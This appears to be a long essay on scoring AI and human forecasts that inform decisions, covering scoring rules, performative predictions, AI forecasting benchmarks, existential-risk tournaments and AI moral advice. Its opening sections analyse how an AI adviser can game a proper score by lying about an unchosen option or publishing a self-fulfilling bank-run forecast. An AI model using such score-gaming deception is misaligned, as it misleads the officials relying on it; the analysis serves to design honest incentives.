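If the adviser is honest, the minister funds A and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser gives A 5% and B 10%, the minister funds B and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A lower score is better, so the adviser improves its score by steering the minister towards a programme that is a fifth as likely to succeed.

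The false forecast for A doesn't affect the adviser's score, because nobody scores it. The forecast for B is accurate, so an evaluator who checked hundreds of such decisions would find the adviser perfectly calibrated. The adviser could also get B funded by exaggerating its chances to 60%, but the evaluator would score that forecast, and the expected score would rise to 0.09 + 0.5² = 0.34.

The Brier score is still proper in the usual sense, because an honest forecast gives the adviser the best expected score once the minister has chosen a programme. But an honest forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better, and the adviser can influence which option the minister chooses. It does best when the minister picks an option whose result is easy to predict. With the logarithmic score, the same deception improves the expected score from 0.69 to 0.33. *Beyond Self-Resolution*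 (2026) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem if the user always takes the option with the best forecast.

Scoring the adviser only for what it adds to an earlier forecast doesn't remove the incentive to lie either. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company has to invest in solar or wind energy. Existing forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind and the expert scores zero, because the expert added nothing to the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar and the expert expects to score 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

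If developers train an AI system on scores from decisions that its own forecasts influenced, training will favour any habit that scores well, including pessimism about promising but uncertain options, whether or not the system plans it.

### Choosing by lottery

Chen and colleagues show that a user can restore the incentive to give honest advice by giving every option some chance of being tried and dividing each score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will study the whole course only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

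Suppose the minister funds the programme with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The adviser's expected Brier scores are then:

| How the minister chooses and the evaluator scores | Honest | A talked down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast, plain score | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Lottery, plain score | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Lottery, score divided by the option's chance | 0.34 | 0.54 |

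The lottery alone isn't enough, because the adviser still gains by lying. If the evaluator divides the score by the funded programme's chance of being picked, the adviser's expected score is the same as if the minister had funded both programmes and the evaluator had scored both forecasts.

In return, the minister has to fund the worse-looking programme, B, one time in ten, which lowers the average success rate from 50% to 46%. Cutting that chance to 1% would keep the success rate close to 50%, but the evaluator would then have to multiply the score by 100 whenever B was funded. If B was funded and succeeded, an honest adviser would get a penalty of 81, compared with an average of 0.34. Such luck would take a very long run of decisions to even out.

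The minister must also accept the result when the lottery picks the worse option. No government would accept that when choosing between war and peace. With job training in 200 towns, though, the lottery amounts to a randomised trial, which would measure the programmes' effects and also give the adviser a reason to be honest.

### Rewarding the adviser for results

The user can instead give the adviser a stake in the outcome. If the adviser gets 1 point when the funded programme succeeds and 0 when it fails, it can expect 0.5 from A and 0.1 from B, so it will recommend A. But it then has no reason to get the probability right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose adding a suitably scaled proper score to the reward for the outcome. If the evaluator subtracts the Brier score from the 1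 or 0 points, an honest adviser's expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²,

which is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B. The adviser now wants the minister to fund the better programme, and misstating that programme's chances still lowers the reward.

The adviser's preference depends on how the two parts are weighted. If the Brier score counted triple, the expected reward would be *p* − 3*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.25 for A and −0.17 for B, and the adviser would again prefer B.

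In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such rewards as shares in the user's project. The adviser buys shares at rising prices until the next one costs more than the adviser thinks it is worth, so the number of shares bought reveals how well the adviser expects the project to do.

They also prove that if the adviser is to recommend the best option, the user can't also reward honesty about anything except that option's expected value. Suppose the adviser expects a programme to create 50 jobs. The user can't reward it for revealing whether this means 50 jobs for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100, because any such reward would tempt the adviser to recommend whichever option is easiest to predict. The adviser also has no incentive to be accurate about the rejected option. It could give B any probability from 0% to 49% without affecting its reward, so a minister who later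 asked how close the decision had been could not rely on the answer.

Somebody also has to define success, and an adviser with a stake in the result has an interest in how it is defined. For example, a reward for placing people in jobs within six months favours programmes that push them into the first vacancy. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses "oracle AI", a proposed safety design in which a system only makes forecasts and does not pursue goals of its own. Training an AI adviser on the results of its advice gives up this separation between forecasting and pursuing goals.

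*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids both lotteries and shares by making advisers compete. The user takes the most favourable forecast any adviser gives for each option, and the advisers' scores add up to zero, so each gains only by beating the others. If one adviser gives A a 5% chance and another gives it 50%, the minister funds A and the first adviser loses. The method requires a second adviser that knows enough to contradict the first, and two copies of the same model might make the same mistake.

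### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far the adviser has influenced the outcome only through the user's choice, but a public forecast can also affect it more directly. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the newspaper publishes the probability *q*, some readers withdraw their money, and the actual probability becomes

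*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

An honest forecast has to be correct after people have reacted to it, so *f*(*q*) must equal *q*. This holds at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts would be honest, but publishing 60% or 90% would probably ruin the bank.

None of the three gets the best Brier score, where lower is better. Under the formula, publishing a forecast of 100% makes the actual probability of a bank run 94.6%, for an expected score of 0.054. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.090. An AI optimizing only its score would therefore publish 100% and very likely cause a run.

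The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast can't affect the event. When it can, the expected score is

(*q* − *f*(*q*))² + *f*(*q*)(1 − *f*(*q*)).

At an honest forecast between 0 and 1, a small change in *q* has almost no effect on the first term but changes the second at a rate of *f*′(*q*)(1 − 2*f*(*q*)). Unless that rate is zero, the forecaster can improve the score by moving away from the honest forecast in whichever direction makes the outcome more predictable. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions and for any smooth strictly proper score, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

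The more influence a forecast has, the more dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. With the Brier score and a yes/no event, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probability is at most half the steepest slope of *f*, the function that gives the actual probability for each forecast. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the actual probability by more than 2, the gap is at most 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scores can shrink the gap almost to zero for yes/no events when the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

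How developers train a model matters too. Suppose they repeatedly retrain the newspaper's AI to match how often runs followed its last forecast, without rewarding it for changing that rate. The forecasts then settle at a value that matches how often runs follow, but which value depends on where they start. Forecasts that start below 60% move to 10%, and those that start above 60% move to 90%. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

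A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. If officials act whenever the forecast is above 50%, and acting always works, no single probability can be right. But a pair of conditional forecasts can be right, one predicting many cases without distancing and the other predicting few cases with it. Conditional forecasts help whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' action. They don't help in the bank example, because the event being forecast is the depositors' reaction to the forecast. Even in the Covid-19 case, the officials will try only one option, so the adviser's incentives are the same as with the job-training programmes.

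### AI forecasts of treatment effects

Economists who run randomised trials often publish a detailed plan before they have results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used these plans to test whether language models can predict a policy's effects. Such predictions can be checked against the trials' results.

Vivalt looked for papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Without seeing the results, AI systems turned the papers' plans into numerical questions, such as how much a pricing change would alter the chance that a visitor to an online shop buys something. The models then answered without web access, giving an expected effect and a range. After screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained, on subjects from school phone bans to help for job seekers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra,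 could be tested only on the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May.

The table gives mean squared errors for those 21 papers, in squared standard deviations. The second column covers the 19 papers with enough information to subtract the sampling error in the trials' results, which no forecaster could predict.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Without sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
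| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Measured against a baseline of the average effect in the other papers, Astra's skill score was 0.39, or 0.55 without sampling error. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. The models also estimated their uncertainty well. For every model except GPT-5.1, 75% to 83% of results fell inside the 80% ranges, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

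These results are impressive, but a model this accurate could still mislead a minister. With sampling error removed, Astra's root mean squared error is about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with about 0.20 for the effects themselves. Much of the error comes from a few badly predicted papers, but nobody knows in advance which ones those will be. The forecasts seem good enough to help decide which of fifty ideas deserve a trial, but not to replace the trial when a lot depends on the answer.

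To guard against leaked results, Vivalt excluded any paper with earlier public findings. The models still predicted results better than the average of the other papers did, even after she removed up to half the papers, starting with those the models had predicted best. Selection is a bigger limitation. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions the AI systems wrote made it into the final sample, mostly because the published papers reported no matching result. Vivalt also points out that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether a minister would do better to ask an AI or an economist.

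### Replaying a strategy game

The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand the conditional ones, according to Alexander, who spoke to its researchers in 2026, about a year after the test. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI had caught up with the best superforecasters on ordinary questions but was still behind them on conditional ones, and they were preparing a new test. This account is second-hand and includes no figures, so it gives little idea of how large the gap was.

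To test causal forecasts, the Institute uses Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilisations expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. Lee and colleagues give a model a report on the game at turn 60 and ask what will happen later. They can also copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the computer's players carry on from there. They can then score a forecast for each version against what happened in that version. They could also find the actual probability of an event by replaying a version many times with different random numbers, which is impossible with a real policy.

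In pilot tests, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models they studied forecast the altered game better, on average, when told about the change. They present this as a demonstration of the method, not a measure of how good the models are.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, went much further, with 475 game worlds and eleven models. They compared each altered game with an unaltered copy, and also made placebo changes that should have had hardly any effect. They measured how well a model predicted the size of an effect by

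1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects).

In the main setting, ten of the eleven models did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would go up or down. But all eleven scored below 0 on predicting the size of the effect, where a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. The models overreacted, shifting their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones.

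Skill at ordinary forecasting didn't guarantee skill at predicting a policy's effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as population and treasury, but several weaker forecasters were better at predicting the direction of an effect. In a smaller experiment, four models advised an AI player on its plans. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, yet its advice lowered the player's average score by 0.66 points compared with letting the player review its own plans. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score by 1.40 points. Four advisers are too few to show which skills make advice useful, but the result is a reason not to choose a policy adviser by its forecasting record.

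The models did better than a forecast of "no effect" in Vivalt's trials and worse in Freeciv. One likely reason is that Vivalt asked for the effect itself, whereas Li and colleagues asked for two separate forecasts and subtracted one from the other, so any inconsistency between the answers counted as a predicted effect. The models had probably also read about many trials similar to Vivalt's, but much less about how these Freeciv games unfold.

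### What carries over to real policy

An official can use the placebo test from Freeciv. Before trusting a forecast that a new bus route will cut unemployment by two points, the official can ask the same system what repainting the buses would do. If it also predicts a two-point drop, its first forecast is weak evidence of the route's effect.

The Freeciv scores themselves are harder to apply. Li and colleagues found that models with higher overall scores in the game also tended to do better in real forecasting tournaments, though each comparison covered only four to six models. Tournaments mostly test ordinary forecasts, so the correlation can't show that a model that predicts the effects of changes in Freeciv well would do the same for a tax. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, so their responses may be a poor guide to how taxpayers would try to reduce what they owe.

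Vivalt's results apply best to programmes that resemble the trials, such as a new scheme for a few thousand job seekers, and less well to the same scheme on a national scale. Training 500 people may help them win jobs that others would have got, but that gain disappears when everyone receives the training. A forecast that is accurate for the trial could therefore be wrong for the national policy.

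Using the forecasts would also change what the scores mean. The models' forecasts did not affect which of Vivalt's trials took place. If a ministry ran trials only of programmes that an AI expected to work, nobody would find out which of the rejected ones would have succeeded, and an AI that was too pessimistic could have no recorded errors. The ministry could prevent this by also testing a few rejected programmes, chosen at random, and giving extra weight to the AI's scores on them.

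None of this is possible when a country makes a decision only once, such as whether to join a currency union. Before it chooses, the government can still ask for a forecast for each option, along with signs that should appear within months, such as a rise in exports. Checking those signs would reveal large errors in the forecast for the option it chose. The forecast for the other option would remain untested, although the decision depended on it just as much.

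## Forecasts of human extinction and other questions without a timely answer

A government that joins a currency union will eventually see how that choice turned out, even though it never sees the alternative. People have to decide what to do about human extinction decades before the outcome, and if it happened, nobody would be left to record it. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to check such forecasts, including comparing them with short-range events, examining their logic and comparing them with other forecasters' opinions.

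### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Institute reported the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*:

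| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, but four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, which fits this explanation.

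Some participants gave more mundane reasons. They argued through written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and by then having forgotten the details. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about extinction is common. The 6% figure is therefore a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

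### How slowly evidence about rare events builds up

Even impartial forecasters would have had little to go on. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of some catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, and that people would survive the catastrophe and could record it. A year with a catastrophe favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1. A quiet year favours the second by 0.999 to 0.99, which is almost nothing. Taking natural logarithms lets us add up the evidence from different years, in units called nats. If the true risk is 1%, the expected evidence for the first forecaster is

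0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats a year.

Evidence of 20 to 1 is ln 20, or about 3 nats, which would take an average of about 213 years to accumulate. The 0.014 nats a year is also the first forecaster's expected lead on the logarithmic score, which gives much more weight than the Brier score to users with very low cost-loss ratios. The expected lead on the Brier score is only 0.009², or 0.000081, a year. Yet the disagreement matters greatly to a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5%, who should take precautions if the first forecaster is right but not if the second is.

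Evidence about extinction can build up in only one direction. Each year of survival slightly favours the 0.1% forecast over the 1% forecast, but if extinction happened, nobody would be left to count it in favour of the 1% forecast. After 331 years of survival, the evidence would favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. If the risk were 1% a year, humanity would still have about a 3.6% chance of lasting that long and drawing the wrong conclusion. Philosophers also dispute whether people can treat their own survival as evidence at all, since they could not have observed anything else.

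The tournament's two medians, 6% and 1%, are just as hard to tell apart. If the true chance of extinction by 2100 were 6%, an outside observer would have to watch about 51 independent copies of the world until then to expect evidence favoring 6% over 1% by 20 to 1.

### Short-range proxy questions

One substitute is to score forecasters on earlier events that bear on the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose organising such events into conditional trees. Forecasters first name an event, *A*, that will either happen or not within a few years. They then estimate the chance of the distant outcome, *X*, both if *A* happens and if it doesn't. A useful *A* makes a large difference to *X*, and forecasters agree on how large. The proposal measures this by

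evidence ratio = gap between the average forecasts of *X* with and without *A* ÷ average spread of opinion within each branch,

with a small constant added to the spread so that it can't be zero. In one example, *A* is whether AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and *X* is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. A tree that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series would have a ratio near zero.

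Once *A* has either happened or not, an evaluator can score the forecasts of *A* and check whether forecasters revised their forecasts of *X* as they had said they would. Suppose a forecaster gives *A* a 20% chance, and gives *X* a 10% chance with *A* and 2% without it. The forecaster should now put *X* at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, and should move to 10% if *A* happens. But *A* happening wouldn't show whether the 10% was accurate. The evidence ratio doesn't show this either, because it measures how much forecasters think *A* matters, and they could all be wrong.

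Proxy questions also can't settle a dispute between people who agree about the proxies. If both sides give an event a 50% chance, the outcome favours neither side. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, although they disagreed sharply about extinction.

### Logical consistency checks

An evaluator can test a set of forecasts against the laws of probability straight away. Suppose an AI system gives both "a Democrat will win" and "a Republican will win" a 60% chance. A gambler could sell the system two 60-cent tickets, one that pays $1 if the Democrat wins and one that pays $1 if the Republican wins. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure inconsistency by the profit such a gambler could guarantee,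 so different kinds of error can be compared on one scale.

Their ten checks include the familiar tests on opposites and rewordings and one on conditional probabilities, which requires that the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A* equal the chance of both. They ran these checks on eight language models from 2024, with various prompts, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. The check on conditional probabilities was the best predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. The check on opposites had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did better on it tended to be less accurate.

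Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because more capable models are better at both. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The answers became more consistent on the checks the system adjusted for, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording, though it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

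A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong and sets a minimum size for the error. If the stated chances of an event and its opposite add up to 120%, at least one of them is off by 10 points or more. Passing a check doesn't limit the error, because two answers can agree and share a large error, as Kev's did in Chen and Li's tests. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions due to resolve in 2028, when the results will show whether consistency is still associated with accuracy in forecasts made several years ahead.

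These checks can reveal a lot about extinction forecasts because people are unused to tiny probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the risk as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. At least one of the two sets of answers must be far off. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, but nobody had tested this.

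### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with strong forecasting records into separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. The score is available as soon as both teams have submitted their forecasts, even if the question will never have an answer.

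People rewarded for matching one another's forecasts might do so without doing any work. Imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the work, and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. The persuasion tournament casts doubt on the second condition, since experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of work.

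The method did well in a randomised test on questions that had answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast things such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on what actually happened, a second competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third received no reward for accuracy. The score below compares the errors of each group's median member with the third group's average error, in standard deviations. A lower score is better.

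| Reward | Error in the central forecast | Error over the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| None for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the central forecasts, the first two groups were statistically indistinguishable. On the whole range, the group rewarded for the outcome did slightly better (p = 0.03). The test shows that rewarding people for predicting good forecasters' answers can motivate them about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome. But aiming for superforecasters' answers was a sensible way to aim for the truth because superforecasters had a proven record on questions of this kind, which nobody has on extinction.

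When forecasters know that they disagree, the method also rewards them for hiding it. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize, and reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. If the forecaster believes 6%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, the best report is

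¼ × 6% + ¾ × 1% = 2.25%.

The model avoids this by assuming that each forecaster's own estimate is also their best guess of everyone else's. That assumption is reasonable for next month's oil price but not for a question two camps have argued over for months. Predictions of other people's answers also need careful labelling. The Institute later revised its report on a panel of AI experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*, after an error over a question that asked panellists to predict other panellists' answers.

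In the persuasion tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. Their accuracy suggests that they understood the other participants well, but someone with a common opinion can predict the group simply by assuming that others think the same way. It may therefore be weak evidence for the lower estimates.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

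Peer prediction uses one person's answer to forecast another's. Suppose several inspectors visit a laboratory separately, and each reports that its safety is "alarming" or "reassuring". The organiser knows from past inspections that when one inspector is alarmed, a colleague is alarmed 70% of the time, and when one is reassured, a colleague is alarmed 20% of the time. The organiser therefore turns each inspector's report into a forecast that a colleague will report "alarming", entering 70% if the inspector reported "alarming" and 20% if the inspector reported "reassuring". The inspector receives that forecast's Brier score.

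An alarmed inspector who expects colleagues to be honest has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for honesty and 0.21 + 0.5² = 0.46 for lying. Lower is better, so the inspector does better by being honest, as does a reassured inspector (0.16 against 0.41). But if all the inspectors agree to report "reassuring" whatever they find, each gets 0.04. The scheme can therefore make honesty a stable outcome, but not the only one.

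The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know these rates. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and the other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it ÷ average predicted share),

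where the average is a geometric one.

Suppose 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 40% say it isn't, but on average they predicted that 75% would say it is and 25% would say it isn't. "It isn't" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and "it is" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The capital is Harrisburg, so the minority is right. Its answer scores higher because people who know the answer also know that many others get it wrong.

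People have an incentive to be honest because their own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who holds a view should expect it to be a little more common than people generally predict, so they expect their honest answer to score best. The proof assumes a large group whose members reason from the same starting beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe choice-matching, in which a person's score depends partly on how well others who chose the same answer predicted the group's answers.

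These methods encourage consistency in Murphy's sense, but they don't establish quality. An unexpectedly common answer about extinction might come from a well-informed minority, or from a close-knit group that is bigger than outsiders realise. Because the methods don't require an outcome, researchers can also try them on moral questions.

### Coherent, agreed and wrong

Suppose two teams estimate the chance that a laboratory accident will start a pandemic. Both use the same register of accidents, and neither knows that it records only one accident in ten. Both put the risk at 0.1% a year when it is really 1%.

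Their forecasts pass every logical check. They put the chance of no such pandemic at 99.9% a year and the risk over ten years at 1.0%, which follows from the yearly figure. Each team predicts the other's median exactly, so both get a perfect score under reciprocal scoring. No answer is more common than predicted, so none earns a bonus under the truth serum. An AI system that had read the same register would also agree with them.

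The true ten-year risk is 9.6%. A laboratory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5% a year would go without protection it ought to buy, and discovering the mistake from the record of pandemics would take about two centuries on average. Someone who checked the register against hospital records could find it in a week. Agreement among forecasters is more informative when they have used different evidence, so an evaluator should ask where the forecasts came from as well as how closely they agree.

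### Does skill on short questions carry over?

People often trust superforecasters on extinction because of their record on questions that resolve within a year or two. By 2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had resolved, which allowed a first test of this trust. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend.

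Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about any of the long-term risks, so it doesn't help anyone choose between the forecasts of 1% and 6%. This result also doesn't show that short-term skill fails to carry over to long-term forecasts, because nobody knows whose long-term forecasts are right. A direct test needs the same people's short-term and long-term forecasts to resolve, and the next batch is due to resolve in 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens, and advised planners to treat survival as a series of challenges lasting five to ten years each.

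The success of the two simple rules is another reason for caution. Over two years, most things change little or keep changing at the same rate, so forecasters can do well by staying close to the status quo, but extinction would be the largest possible break with it. AI forecasters have the same gap in their records. Good Judgment points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that most of the benchmark's resolved questions were short-range, while the longer-range ones were still pending.

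### The record on AI progress

AI progress is a useful intermediate case, because it has often broken with the past but still produces answers within a few years. Many forecasters have expected it to be slower than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects several of the examples below:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
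| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate at the end of 2026: superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026: 32% (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem: median of over 1,000 AI researchers, about 2054 | September 2026 |

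The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters both mistakenly gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. AI forecasters had by then roughly caught up with the best humans in tournaments.

A single miss of this kind proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. A long list of misses looks much worse, but Alexander notes that some experts still don't accept that there is a problem. The best argument on their side is that the questions are correlated. If language models improve faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low together. When *n* questions have errors with a correlation of ρ, they provide as much information about average bias as

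*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth about 1.9, and no number of them could be worth more than two.

On the persuasion tournament's four resolved questions about AI performance, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. These results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but by closer to 3 to 1 if all four reflected a single surprise.

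Correlation between errors is a weaker defence when forecasters miss in successive years. Forecasters who saw AI beat their expectations one year could correct for it the next, so they shouldn't keep erring in the same direction. Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. A well-calibrated forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low each year, and would be too low four years in a row only one time in 16.

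Not all forecasts show this bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the forecasts of 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on one programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and on AI companies' revenue ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts in an earlier survey of AI researchers with what happened over the next six years and judged them "just right" overall. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

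Superforecasters may do worse on AI because they earned their reputations in other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that those on its AI panel had excelled in geopolitical tournaments, where the status quo is often a good guide. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The two groups now nearly agree, but both have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress, so their agreement is little reason to trust the dates.

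Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk of extinction, because the risk also depends on how dangerous powerful AI would be and how well people could control it. The record is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' slower expectations for AI, and to doubt any low estimate of risk that relies on them, but it can't show that the experts' 6% is right. The same experts were more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

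A government may not need to know which group is right. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100, which is 0.1 percentage points on the superforecasters' estimate and 0.6 on the experts'. The measure is worth adopting on either estimate if it costs less than 0.1% of the loss it is meant to prevent, and on neither if it costs more than 0.6%. The decision depends on whose forecast to believe only if the cost is between those limits.

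## Moral advice with no agreed right answer

In The Ethicist, a weekly column in The New York Times Magazine, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and three colleagues compared his advice with GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

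These ratings measure perceived quality, because the raters had no answer key and "correct" meant that the advice seemed correct to them. More raters would give a more precise average opinion but no evidence that the opinion was right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

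Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) give an idea of how large such differences are in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They compared Appiah's answers with those of the older GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release. The raters were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. None knew who had written which answer. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher (0.08 standard deviations), with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48 points. Raters who had to choose between the two answers picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The 11 experts who made this choice picked it 55.5% of the time, but they were too few to rule out an even split.

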